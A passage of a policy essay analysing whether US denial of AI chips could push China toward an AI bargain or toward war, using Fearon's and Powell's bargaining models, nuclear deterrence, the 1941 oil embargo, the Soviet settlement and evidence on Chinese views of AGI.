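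Washington can't take back a chip once it is in China, and chips remain useful for years. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the tighter rules of 2023. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026) estimated in March that the H200 rule could allow exports of up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power China could produce that year. Suppose China makes one unit of compute a year and buys four from the United States. After two years it has ten. If Washington then stops the sales, China keeps all ten and adds one a year instead of five. If China had rented the eight American units instead, Washington could immediately cut off access to them, leaving China with two.

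Chinese companies have also shown they will accept this kind of dependence. ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models on American chips in foreign data centres while their government was discouraging them from buying such chips for use in China. The transactional approach would make this arrangement official and put it under the control of American cloud companies. However, Beijing may forbid its companies to rely on rented compute if Washington openly uses it as leverage. Each threat to cut off access would also give Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei chips, as happened after the H20 ban.

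The plan in AI Frontiers is a compromise between withholding chips and selling them freely. Before 2022, American policy generally aimed to stay one or two generations ahead in important technologies, and the plan would restore that approach while also limiting quantities. Washington would let China buy chips about as good as those it can mass-produce, but only while total American compute stayed 8 or 9 times China's. The H200 would fail the first test because it has about a third more processing power than Huawei's 910C. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a compute ratio of at least 10 to 1.

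A fixed ratio would protect the American lead while keeping some Chinese customers, but it has two weaknesses as a bargaining tool. First, Beijing would have an incentive to hide chips, because a lower estimate of its compute would allow it to buy more. It would have plenty of room to do so, since the government's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output was a quarter of SemiAnalysis's. Second, if sales depended only on the ratio, China could not get more chips by agreeing to limits on AI. To offer more chips in return for an agreement, Washington would have to loosen the ratio and give up part of the lead the rule was meant to protect.

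## Would a China that expected to fall behind bargain or fight?

Advocates of chip denial expect China to negotiate if it believes it is losing, while critics expect it to do something desperate. Either could be right under political scientists' general theory of states whose rivals are about to become much stronger, depending mainly on how suddenly the balance of power would shift and how damaging a war would be.

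### Why a deal normally exists

War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement would end it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders still go to war instead of making such a deal.

The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier model of the AI race, except that p is now China's chance of winning a war and the costs are those of fighting it. If p is 0.45 and each side's cost is 0.15, any deal that gives China a share between 0.30 and 0.60 is better for both sides than war. As in the earlier model, a weaker China would have to accept worse terms, but there would still be a deal that both sides preferred to war.

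Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach such a deal. One is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and it may gain by bluffing. Talks can't always resolve this, because a bluffing government would say the same things as an honest one. The other is the commitment problem, which also weakens Aschenbrenner's offer to China.

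Fearon considered a third possibility, that some prizes cannot be divided, such as which prince gets a throne. A DSA looks like such a prize, since two rivals can't both have one. But Fearon found this explanation less compelling, because states can usually compensate the loser in some other way. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that such cases are really commitment problems. A country that won a DSA could share the benefits with its rival, but the rival would have no way to make it keep sharing.

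### How an expected shift in power can destroy the deal

Fearon thought the common explanation for preventive war, that a declining state attacks because it will be weaker later, was incomplete. The rising state does not want a war while it is still relatively weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions now and promise more later. The declining state attacks only if it doesn't trust the rising state to keep that promise.

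Powell worked out when that happens. A state that is temporarily strong can secure a certain share by fighting today. To keep it at peace, its rival has to offer at least as much over time, and because the rival can hand over only so much at once, most of the offer consists of promises. Once the rival has become stronger, it may want to break them, and Powell writes that it is certain to want to if the shift in power is "sufficiently large and rapid". The temporarily strong state foresees this and fights before it weakens. Here that state would be China, which would only have to be much stronger today than it expects to be later, not stronger than the United States.

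This example uses invented numbers to show the mechanism. The two countries divide something worth 1 in each period. China's chance of winning a war is p1 now and p2 later, c is what it would lose by fighting whether or not it won, and d is the weight it puts on the future. If d is 0.9, the present period counts for a tenth of the total and all later periods together count for nine tenths.

If China fights now, it can expect p1 − c. If it stays at peace, the most the United States can give it in the present period is everything, which is worth 1 − d. Afterwards the United States will give only what China could get by fighting at that point, which is p2 − c, or nothing if that is negative. China therefore fights now if

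(p1 − c) − d × max(0, p2 − c) > 1 − d.

With p1 = 0.45, p2 = 0.10 and c = 0.15, the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 0.10, so China fights, even though it would probably lose and the United States would give it everything today. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | War |
| War costs China 0.40 instead of 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Peace |
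| China has a guaranteed future share of 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.10 | Peace |
| China's later chance of winning is 0.40, not 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.10 | Peace |
| China's chance of winning is only 0.20 now | 0.05 | 0.10 | Peace |

The last two rows matter most for chip denial. The danger of war arises when China is fairly strong now and expects to be weak soon. China does not fight if it is already weak or expects to decline only a little. The speed of the fall matters as much as its size. If China's chance of winning dropped from 0.45 to 0.10 in seven steps of 0.05, one per period, the left side would never exceed 0.075, and China would accept a slightly worse deal each time.

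Chip denial by itself works slowly, because the ratio between the two countries' stocks of chips changes over years. China would fall behind suddenly only if recursive self-improvement quickly turned a lead in compute into a lead in military power.

A bargain could avoid the problem by limiting the shift. If an agreement slowed AI development in both countries enough to keep p2 near 0.40, China would not need to trust a dominant America, because America would not become dominant. The AI Futures Project's Plan A works roughly this way. But limits on AI also affect future bargaining power. Powell treats disputes over things that affect future bargaining power as another case of the same commitment problem, and gives the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 as an example. If China gave up a chip programme or opened its data centres to inspectors, it might face new demands in the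 next round of talks and be less able to resist them.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state that must spend heavily, year after year, to deter an attack may decide that a war to remove the threat would be cheaper. An endless AI race could become that expensive, but the expected losses from war would have to be very small by comparison, which is hard to imagine between nuclear powers.

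### Doubt, retaliation, sabotage and broken promises

The example assumes China is certain that its chance of winning will fall to 0.10. Suppose instead that Chinese leaders think this will happen with probability q, and that otherwise their chance will stay at 0.45. The left side becomes 0.30 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 0.30, and China fights only if q is above about 26 percent. If war costs 0.30 instead of 0.15, q has to be above 63 percent. The more war costs, the surer China must be of its decline before it fights, so doubt is more likely to prevent a war when war is costly.

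Patell and Guest point out that Beijing might doubt whether AI can produce a DSA at all, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether Washington would use it to threaten China's survival. If Chinese leaders thought each of these was as likely as not, and independent of the others, the combined risk would be 12.5 percent, well below 26 percent. Successful chip denial could make the second almost certain, raising the combined risk to 25 percent. If Beijing also took the denial as a sign of hostility and raised its estimate of the third to 80 percent, the combined risk would reach 40 percent, and China would fight in the example.

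Patell and Guest add that Chinese leaders might expect any American DSA to be temporary, because China would catch up in AI or find another source of strength. A promise of restraint would then only have to last until the balance changed again.

Even a small risk of nuclear war can be enough to deter China, because the possibility of nuclear retaliation raises c, the cost of war. Suppose Chinese leaders thought a war had a 5 percent chance of turning nuclear, and regarded a nuclear exchange as five times as bad as losing everything in dispute. That would add 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 to c, taking it from 0.15 to 0.40, and China would stay at peace.

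China also has options between war and acceptance. Sabotage of the kind MAIM predicts would harm China much less than a war and might delay the shift in power. That makes it the more likely response, though the United States could retaliate and start the war China had hoped to avoid.

The guaranteed share in the table is the least realistic assumption, because no court can enforce an American promise. If China believes the United States will keep a promise of 0.25 with probability b, the left side is 0.30 − 0.225 × b, and peace requires b to be at least 89 percent. With a promise of 0.50, b would need to be only 44 percent. But the United States would also gain more by breaking a larger promise, so China would have reason to trust it less. Washington would have to make its promises believable by other means, such as giving up some of its ability to exploit a lead.

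### Nuclear deterrence against a DSA

China's nuclear weapons already give it one guarantee that does not depend on American goodwill, because they would make war devastating for any attacker. A country that wanted a decisive strategic advantage would have to overcome them, and Fearon argued in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even superintelligence probably could not do so.

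To disarm a country like China, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. If the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, its chance of destroying them all would be 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. The defender could use decoys to lower that chance further. A cyberattack on the command network might disable the weapons for a time, but the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

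Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. The defender would have to stop hypersonic missiles, which can change course unpredictably, along with large numbers of decoys. Even if it could, its rival could smuggle in small nuclear devices or send underwater drones towards its ports. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

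In a 2025 article on AI and nuclear deterrence that Patell and Guest cite, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also expect deterrence to be hard to overcome. Patell and Guest, summarizing this literature, write that a country could make retaliation bearable only if "a battery of demanding technical conditions" held.

The hacking abilities that AI models acquired in 2026 make a cyberattack on nuclear command systems more worrying than when these authors wrote, but they do not make submarines easier to find. Fearon recommends isolating command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. He concedes that his argument would fail if AI could control the minds of the people who run those systems, but he considers that fanciful.

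If Fearon is right, greater strength gives a country little power over a nuclear-armed rival. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker, and a nuclear confrontation to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can win if it cares more. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States has been unable to make it give up its nuclear programme. In a dispute over the survival of Communist rule in China, Beijing would surely care more than Washington.

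This weakens the critics' case against chip denial, because a China with secure nuclear weapons has little reason to start a desperate war. It also weakens the case for the bargaining strategy, because a China willing to risk more than the United States over its vital interests has little reason to accept American terms, however far behind it is in AI. Fearon concludes that there is less need for costly or extreme measures to stop another state from getting the technology first.

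The argument is less reassuring about the short run. Until the other side adapted, AI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and the countermeasures could themselves be dangerous. Fearon thinks it unlikely that a leader would calmly plan such a strike. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

### How likely researchers think an attack is

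RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged the probability of preventive war over AI to be low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. According to the AI research newsletter Import AI, the later version finds that the danger is greatest when leaders believe that the technology will bring explosive growth and decisive military gains, and that whoever gets there first will stay ahead. Denying China chips to bring about a bargain also depends on Beijing believing much the same things.

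Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from getting one. The state with the monopoly would have new weapons that its rival did not yet have, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would be attacking a stronger opponent on uncertain evidence. Past preventive strikes fit this pattern. When Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither country had nuclear weapons with which to respond.

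Critics who fear that chip denial would drive a desperate China to attack may therefore be worrying about the less likely attacker. The United States, having won the race, might be tempted to attack a China that was about to catch up. Effective chip denial would make such an attack less likely by keeping China further behind without force.

China may also have little interest in stopping American progress. In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that Beijing might be content to let Americans reach advanced AI first, then steal what it could of their research and use the technology more effectively than the Americans did. In that case, a Chinese attack on American laboratories would destroy the work that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AI system built by a private company.

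Chip denial interferes with this strategy, because China would need many chips to run the models it had copied. If Beijing is calm about American progress because it can follow closely behind, losing that option leaves it with a harder choice between negotiating, resisting and falling behind.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are much more pessimistic, and warn that destabilising advances in AI could "raise the odds of great-power conflict". Patell and Guest place them at one extreme of the debate over preventive conflict, and Burdette and colleagues at the other. Part of the gap arises because Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage as well as military attack. China could be likely to sabotage a data centre and still be unlikely to start a war.

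Mazarr points out that a country could prevent an attack if it reached superintelligence first. China would therefore have to strike early, when its evidence was weakest.

Fearon's own theory can lead to the pessimistic view. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies his 1995 paper to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mainly because of commitment problems. The post and Fearon's 2025 chapter use the same theory but make different assumptions about how much AI could shift power. If nuclear deterrence holds, no AI breakthrough can reduce China's prospects as far or as fast as Powell's mechanism requires.

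All these assessments are judgments, since nobody has data on wars over AI. RAND's date from 2025, when Mueller assumed that human-level AI would not appear before the 2030s and that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it. AI has since advanced quickly enough to make the first assumption doubtful. A shorter timetable would give China less time to adapt its nuclear forces and make the shift in power more abrupt.

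### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Critics of economic pressure often cite the American oil embargo on Japan. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and within weeks the freeze became an oil embargo. Japan, which bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had reserves for perhaps two years, attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

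The political scientist Dale Copeland uses the case to support his trade expectations theory. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he argues that a country's dependence on trade encourages peace only as long as its leaders expect the trade to continue. If they expect a cutoff, dependence becomes a reason to fight while they still have the means. On this theory, selling chips to China and then threatening to stop could be more dangerous than never selling them.

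Japan's decision also resembles the worked example. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of the size of the American fleet in 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944, as new American ships came into service. Japan's odds of winning a war were already poor in 1941, and waiting would make them worse.

Japan tried to bargain first. In November 1941 it offered to leave southern Indochina if the United States restored its oil supply. Washington answered with broader terms, including withdrawal from China, where Japan had been at war since 1937. Dean Acheson, the State Department official who administered the freeze, thought any rational Japanese leader would expect an attack on the United States to end in disaster. The war did end in disaster for Japan, but its leaders had believed that accepting the American terms would also ruin their country.

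Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call work like Copeland's insightful but object that it does not trace leaders' expectations of trade to objective features of the international system. That makes the theory hard to use for prediction. Historians can find documents after a war showing that leaders feared a cutoff, but nobody can say in advance which chip rule would convince Beijing that one was coming. Monteiro and Debs also think large, rapid shifts in economic power are exceedingly rare, although rapidly self-improving AI could be an exception.

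Another objection is that Japan's conquests provoked the embargo, so fear of the embargo cannot have caused them. Copeland replies that Japan expanded partly because Western countries had raised barriers to its trade earlier in the 1930s. Even if he is right, American officials in 1941 faced a government that was already using force, and continuing to sell it oil would have helped it fight.

China's position also differs from Japan's in 1941 in ways that make war less likely. Japan's ships and aircraft used up their fuel, so its forces could estimate roughly when they would have to stop. Chips last for years and China makes some of its own, so Chinese developers can keep working under the controls, even as they fall further behind. Japan could hope to replace American oil by seizing the Dutch East Indies, but China would gain little by seizing Taiwan's chip factories, for the reasons Pottinger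 gives. The asset freeze ended nearly all of Japan's trade with the United States, while China still sells Americans a great deal and can retaliate by withholding rare earths. China would also be fighting a United States that has nuclear weapons, which it did not yet have when Japan attacked.

A chip policy designed to force an agreement would resemble the 1941 oil embargo on Japan more closely than the present controls do, since they come with no demands. The embargo became so dangerous partly because Washington attached demands that Japan's leaders would not accept, while their oil reserves were running down. The resemblance would be stronger if Washington told Beijing to sign a far-reaching AI agreement by a certain date or lose all its foreign compute, though the goods and the weapons involved would still be different.

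### The Soviet settlement of the 1980s

The Soviet Union is the best-known modern case of a declining great power that settled. By the early 1980s its economy had nearly stopped growing, and it was years behind in computing. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, it agreed in 1987 to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles, and it destroyed more than twice as many as the United States did. In 1988 Gorbachev announced a cut of half a million troops. A year later he let the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, and in 1990 he accepted a united Germany in NATO.

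Scholars disagree about how much of this was due to the decline. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the cost of competing with a richer coalition, together with isolation from the international production of advanced technology, left Moscow with few alternatives. Their account is the best historical support for chip denial, because Western technology controls contributed to that isolation. Robert English replies that other Soviet leaders could have kept competing despite the same economic problems, and that Gorbachev and his advisers gave way because they had new ideas about security.

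The years just before Gorbachev support English's argument. The Soviet economy was already in trouble in 1983, but Yuri Andropov's government responded with fear of a surprise American nuclear attack and ordered its spies to look for signs of one. Two years later Gorbachev, with a weaker economy, began to negotiate seriously. The outcome of pressure on China would likewise depend on who led the country when the pressure took effect.

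Copeland explains the Soviet settlement with the same theory he applies to Japan. He argues that Soviet leaders became more cooperative as they came to expect more trade and technology from the West. If so, the pressure worked because relief seemed available. A policy that ruled out any future chip sales would give China no such relief, though Washington could offer it other economic benefits.

Gorbachev could also take risks that a Chinese leader facing an American DSA could not. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, which no American president could take away and which protected it from invasion however badly its economy did. They served the same purpose as the guaranteed share in the worked example. The Soviet decline was also slow enough for both sides to adjust through years of negotiation.

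If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, China is in a similar position to the Soviet Union, and falling behind in AI would not threaten its survival. Its leaders could then safely settle, but they could also safely refuse, as Soviet leaders had done for decades. If he is wrong and American AI could soon neutralise China's nuclear weapons, the Soviet precedent offers little reassurance, because Moscow never had to decide whether to fight before it lost its deterrent.

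The Soviet case has another drawback as an example for Beijing. In 1991, the year Gorbachev signed a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the country broke up. Historians do not generally blame arms control for this, but the warning that Townhall's writer heard in Beijing links the two. Before making any large concession, a Chinese leader who shares that view would want to be sure that an AI agreement would leave the party in power.

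## How Beijing and Washington read each other's intentions

Chip denial can produce a bargain only if Chinese leaders believe that AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), that China is losing the race for one, and that Washington would settle for less than supremacy. There is little public evidence that they believe AI could provide a DSA. Chinese developers openly admit that they are short of compute, but their government does not seem to think this means China is losing. Chinese officials say that Washington would not settle for less than supremacy.

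Outsiders cannot know what Xi Jinping and the few people around him privately think about advanced AI. Researchers have to infer it from plans, budgets, speeches and newspaper articles, and a government might keep quiet about its fear of a decisive strategic advantage.

### Whether Beijing believes a DSA is possible

Americans who expect a DSA usually expect it to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It is meant to spread AI through industry, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government also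 has not put the country's compute under central control, as it would probably have to for a national AGI project.

A government with this view may still want to lead in AI, but it has little reason to fear that a rival two years ahead could dominate it permanently. Countries that electrified late were poorer as a result, but they did not have to obey the countries that electrified first.

Beijing's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, is more ambitious. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the government wants to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". But the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as the existing models that write both letters and computer programs, and much of the disagreement about Chinese policy is about how to translate it.

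Matthew Johnson prefers the ambitious reading in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, 2025). He traces the term back to the government's 2017 AI plan and argues that the state pursues frontier research and wide adoption together because each helps the other. The English translator of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an article from the Chinese military's official newspaper, objects that much of Johnson's evidence fits "general-purpose AI" better. The Five-Year Plan may be an exception. Its sentence about exploring pathways probably does refer to AGI, since Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models and the government hardly needs to explore pathways toward them. But AGI is only one item in a list that includes embodied AI and swarm intelligence.

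Some Chinese company leaders say openly that they want to build AGI. In autumn 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a talk on his company's path to AGI and then to superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution writes in his newsletter, High Capacity, that Wu stressed that AI would repeatedly improve itself. But a company can want to build AGI without believing that whoever builds it first will rule everyone else. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, told Transformer that he doesn't see much of an "epic, messianic narrative" about AGI in China. Several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, it is less likely to appear suddenly in an American data centre.

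The most alarmed writing comes from the military. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng work at China's National Defense University, and Hu was the chief designer of the armed forces' first large-scale computer war game. In January 2025 they argued that AGI would differ from earlier military AI because it would speed up science. They thought it might favour attackers so strongly that striking first became the best defence, and that the weaker side might get no chance to act. They told readers to guard against "an adversary's AGI surprise strike".

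That is close to fearing a DSA. But Rong and Hu also recalled that many countries had expected too much of cyberweapons, and warned that it is easy to overestimate an adversary's AGI. Their translator found no follow-up to the article, and says that Chinese military writing on AI has since turned to practical matters such as procurement. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise emphasise integrating AI into military operations. The Chinese military's most ambitious goal is to match or surpass American forces by mid-century, a timetable that fits poorly with a belief that AI will settle the balance of power within a few years.

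Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* infers from Chinese behaviour that China's leaders do not believe in recursive self-improvement. If they did, it argues, they would not be so relaxed about American models being a year or two ahead. Its account of Chinese thinking draws mostly on personal conversations. The inference is also weaker than it looks, because a country without enough chips has to concentrate on applications whatever its leaders believe. China might behave in much the same way if its leaders privately feared American superintelligence but could not yet compete for it.

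### Whether Beijing thinks it is losing

Chinese developers openly acknowledge their shortage of compute. At a meeting at Tsinghua University in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones.

But a shortage of compute means losing only if compute decides the contest. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China expects to take about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it accepts that its models will lag by a year or two and uses smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep the gap from growing. It hopes to win by putting its weaker AI into factories, robots and drones while the better American models are used in data centres to answer questions.

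If Chinese leaders think this way, chip denial sets them back mainly where they already expected to be behind. It would convince them they were losing only if it also held back the factories and drones. That is possible in principle, because running AI also takes chips, but would require much tighter controls than Washington has managed so far.

The Chinese press is optimistic about China's prospects in AI. In September, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) cited Clément Delangue, head of the American company Hugging Face, who thought China was winning in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and might catch up with American developers that year. A state newspaper has reasons to print such remarks whatever officials privately think. Still, Chinese models are only slightly behind American ones, which makes the optimism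 believable, and an official who shares it will feel little pressure to settle.

### Signs of change in 2026

At the World AI Conference in 2026, Xi again described AI as a public good and emphasised open source, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). He presented a new international AI organisation, with 29 founding signatories and a headquarters in Shanghai, as a milestone. Leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to stop releasing their models openly. This is better evidence of Beijing's expectations than the wording of its plans, because a government that expected the best AI to bring lasting dominance would probably not let its companies give their models away. However, Asia Society warns that the consensus for openness may be less durable than the laboratories believe.

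It also argues that proposals about losing control of AI are unlikely to win support in China. Proposals to stop criminals or terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons may do better. China might therefore sign a limited agreement on misuse without believing in superintelligence. It would be much less likely to accept the ten-year slowdown that the AI Futures Project wants.

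Other evidence suggests growing concern. In September 2026 the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. He could have meant hacking, leaks or unrest as easily as superintelligence. ChinaTalk describes Chinese interest in AI that improves itself. That interest matters more for chip denial, because the shortage of compute would look much worse to Chinese leaders if they came to expect rapid self-improvement.

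The bargaining strategy depends on Beijing becoming convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. ChinaTalk quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who said in December 2025 that he was relieved the Chinese government did not seem "AGI-pilled", or convinced of this. He feared that a government which reached that conclusion late would have to do more to catch up, with possibly dangerous results.

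### How Beijing reads Washington

In September 2026 Chinese officials and newspapers responded to two American moves within a few days, and some reports confused the responses. On 9 September the commerce ministry answered American agencies that had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Its spokesperson called the accusations further proof of America's "pursuit of technological hegemony and computing power monopoly" (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presented the hegemony charge as a reply to Amodei's essay on pacing, but that essay did not appear until 12 September, and the ministry was describing American policy rather than one chief executive's opinions.

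The ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese AI companies. In the same statement, it offered to hold the AI talks that the two presidents had already agreed to, on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. Beijing is evidently willing to talk even while accusing Washington of seeking hegemony.

The Foreign Ministry's official reply to Amodei, on 14 September, was milder. Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

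State media were harsher. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. In the newspaper's news report, the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation while wanting to slow China down and widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies gain from making AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese competition.

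A state newspaper chose these experts, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese scholars think in general. Still, the commercial explanation is a problem for the bargaining strategy, because someone who regards American warnings about superintelligence as marketing will see chip denial as a trade barrier and have no reason to sign an AI agreement to avoid a danger they think the companies exaggerate.

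Xiang read the essay correctly. According to Global Times, Amodei wrote that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Amodei's two aims do not strictly contradict each other, since rivals can cooperate to prevent accidents while competing in everything else, as Washington and Moscow did. But Chinese readers are not the only ones who find the combination puzzling. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a New York institution independent of the Chinese government, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to frontier compute. She thinks each country wants to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it.

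The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI, saying that America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins." Within two days, Beijing had heard both Amodei, who wanted a slowdown, and Trump, who did not want one, talk about the need to stay ahead of China.

Beijing may not dismiss what a private company's chief executive writes, because its military has not always separated American companies from the American state. Wenquan Xiao's dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, examined more than 11,000 Chinese military publications from around the time of AlphaGo, the program with which Google's DeepMind beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. It estimated statistically what would have happened without AlphaGo and found that the program caused a significant increase in Chinese military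 publications on AI. A reading of the texts confirmed that military researchers took DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American power, although DeepMind is based in London.

This was one event, ten years ago, and military researchers are not the Chinese leadership. But American companies have since moved closer to their government. Patell and Guest point to Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million, awarded to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. They add that a rival might believe the links are close even where few exist. If Beijing believes this, White House reassurances will not be enough while American laboratories talk about locking in a lead.

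The White House has not been very reassuring either. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that this language made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. According to Transformer, the plan seeks dominance mainly through wide adoption of American technology, which is much less than a decisive strategic advantage, but a Chinese official could easily miss the difference.

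Even a sincere American promise might not be enough, because intentions can change. Patell and Guest model a rival that believes America's present leaders mean no harm but sees a probability p that they, or their successors, will become aggressive once they have a DSA. If a preventive conflict would cost the rival c and American domination would cost it V, it holds back only if

p ≤ c / V.

If domination would be ten times as bad as a conflict, any p above 10 percent is too high. In practice Beijing could tolerate a higher p, because the condition assumes that the United States is certain to get a decisive strategic advantage. But Washington has reversed its chip policy several times since 2022, so it would be risky for a Chinese planner to assume that the chance of Washington's broader intentions changing is below 10 percent.

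### What Washington thinks China wants

Many Americans believe that China is racing them to superintelligence. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. Key officials in the Biden administration came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that its first owner would gain lasting dominance. Trump's officials have been more divided about AGI but still speak of a race.

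Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has studied how technology companies promoted this idea with three colleagues, one of whom summarises their work in Transformer. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal at Facebook, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal.

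Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors constructed almost the entire story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

A claim can be true even if a company benefits from it, and Transformer's writer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe this one. The companies also draw opposite conclusions about chips. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to withhold them, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The critics have financial ties too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research institutions that Transformer says helped shape Biden's policy.

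China's actions provide better evidence against a race. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese spending is also small by American standards. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese laboratory, had raised about 2 billion dollars, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested 13 billion in OpenAI. However, Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector, where a secret programme would most likely be.

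The success of Chinese models has revived the argument over whether China is racing towards AGI. A contributor to The Wire China, a magazine on the Chinese economy, wrote that it does not appear to be. After the release of Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 in 2026, another contributor called it a misconception that Chinese laboratories were not focused on the frontier. Both could be right, since a laboratory can pursue the frontier while its government mainly wants to improve manufacturing.

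Whether China's capabilities or its intentions matter more to Washington depends on the purpose of chip denial. If Washington only wants to prevent China from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, it has to worry about what Chinese laboratories can build, whatever Beijing intends, because Beijing's intentions could change after the models exist. If Washington wants to bargain, it needs to know what the Chinese government fears and wants.

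### What each misreading would do

The same chip policy would have very different effects depending on what Chinese leaders believe.

| What Chinese leaders believe | Likely response to chip denial |
|---|---|
| AI cannot produce a DSA | Treat denial as a trade dispute, build more chips at home and retaliate through trade |
| A DSA is possible and China can win one | Race harder and hide the effort |
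| A DSA is possible, China is losing, and Washington would settle | Negotiate |
| A DSA is possible, China is losing, and Washington wants supremacy | Look for ways to stop the United States, such as sabotage or pressure on Taiwan |

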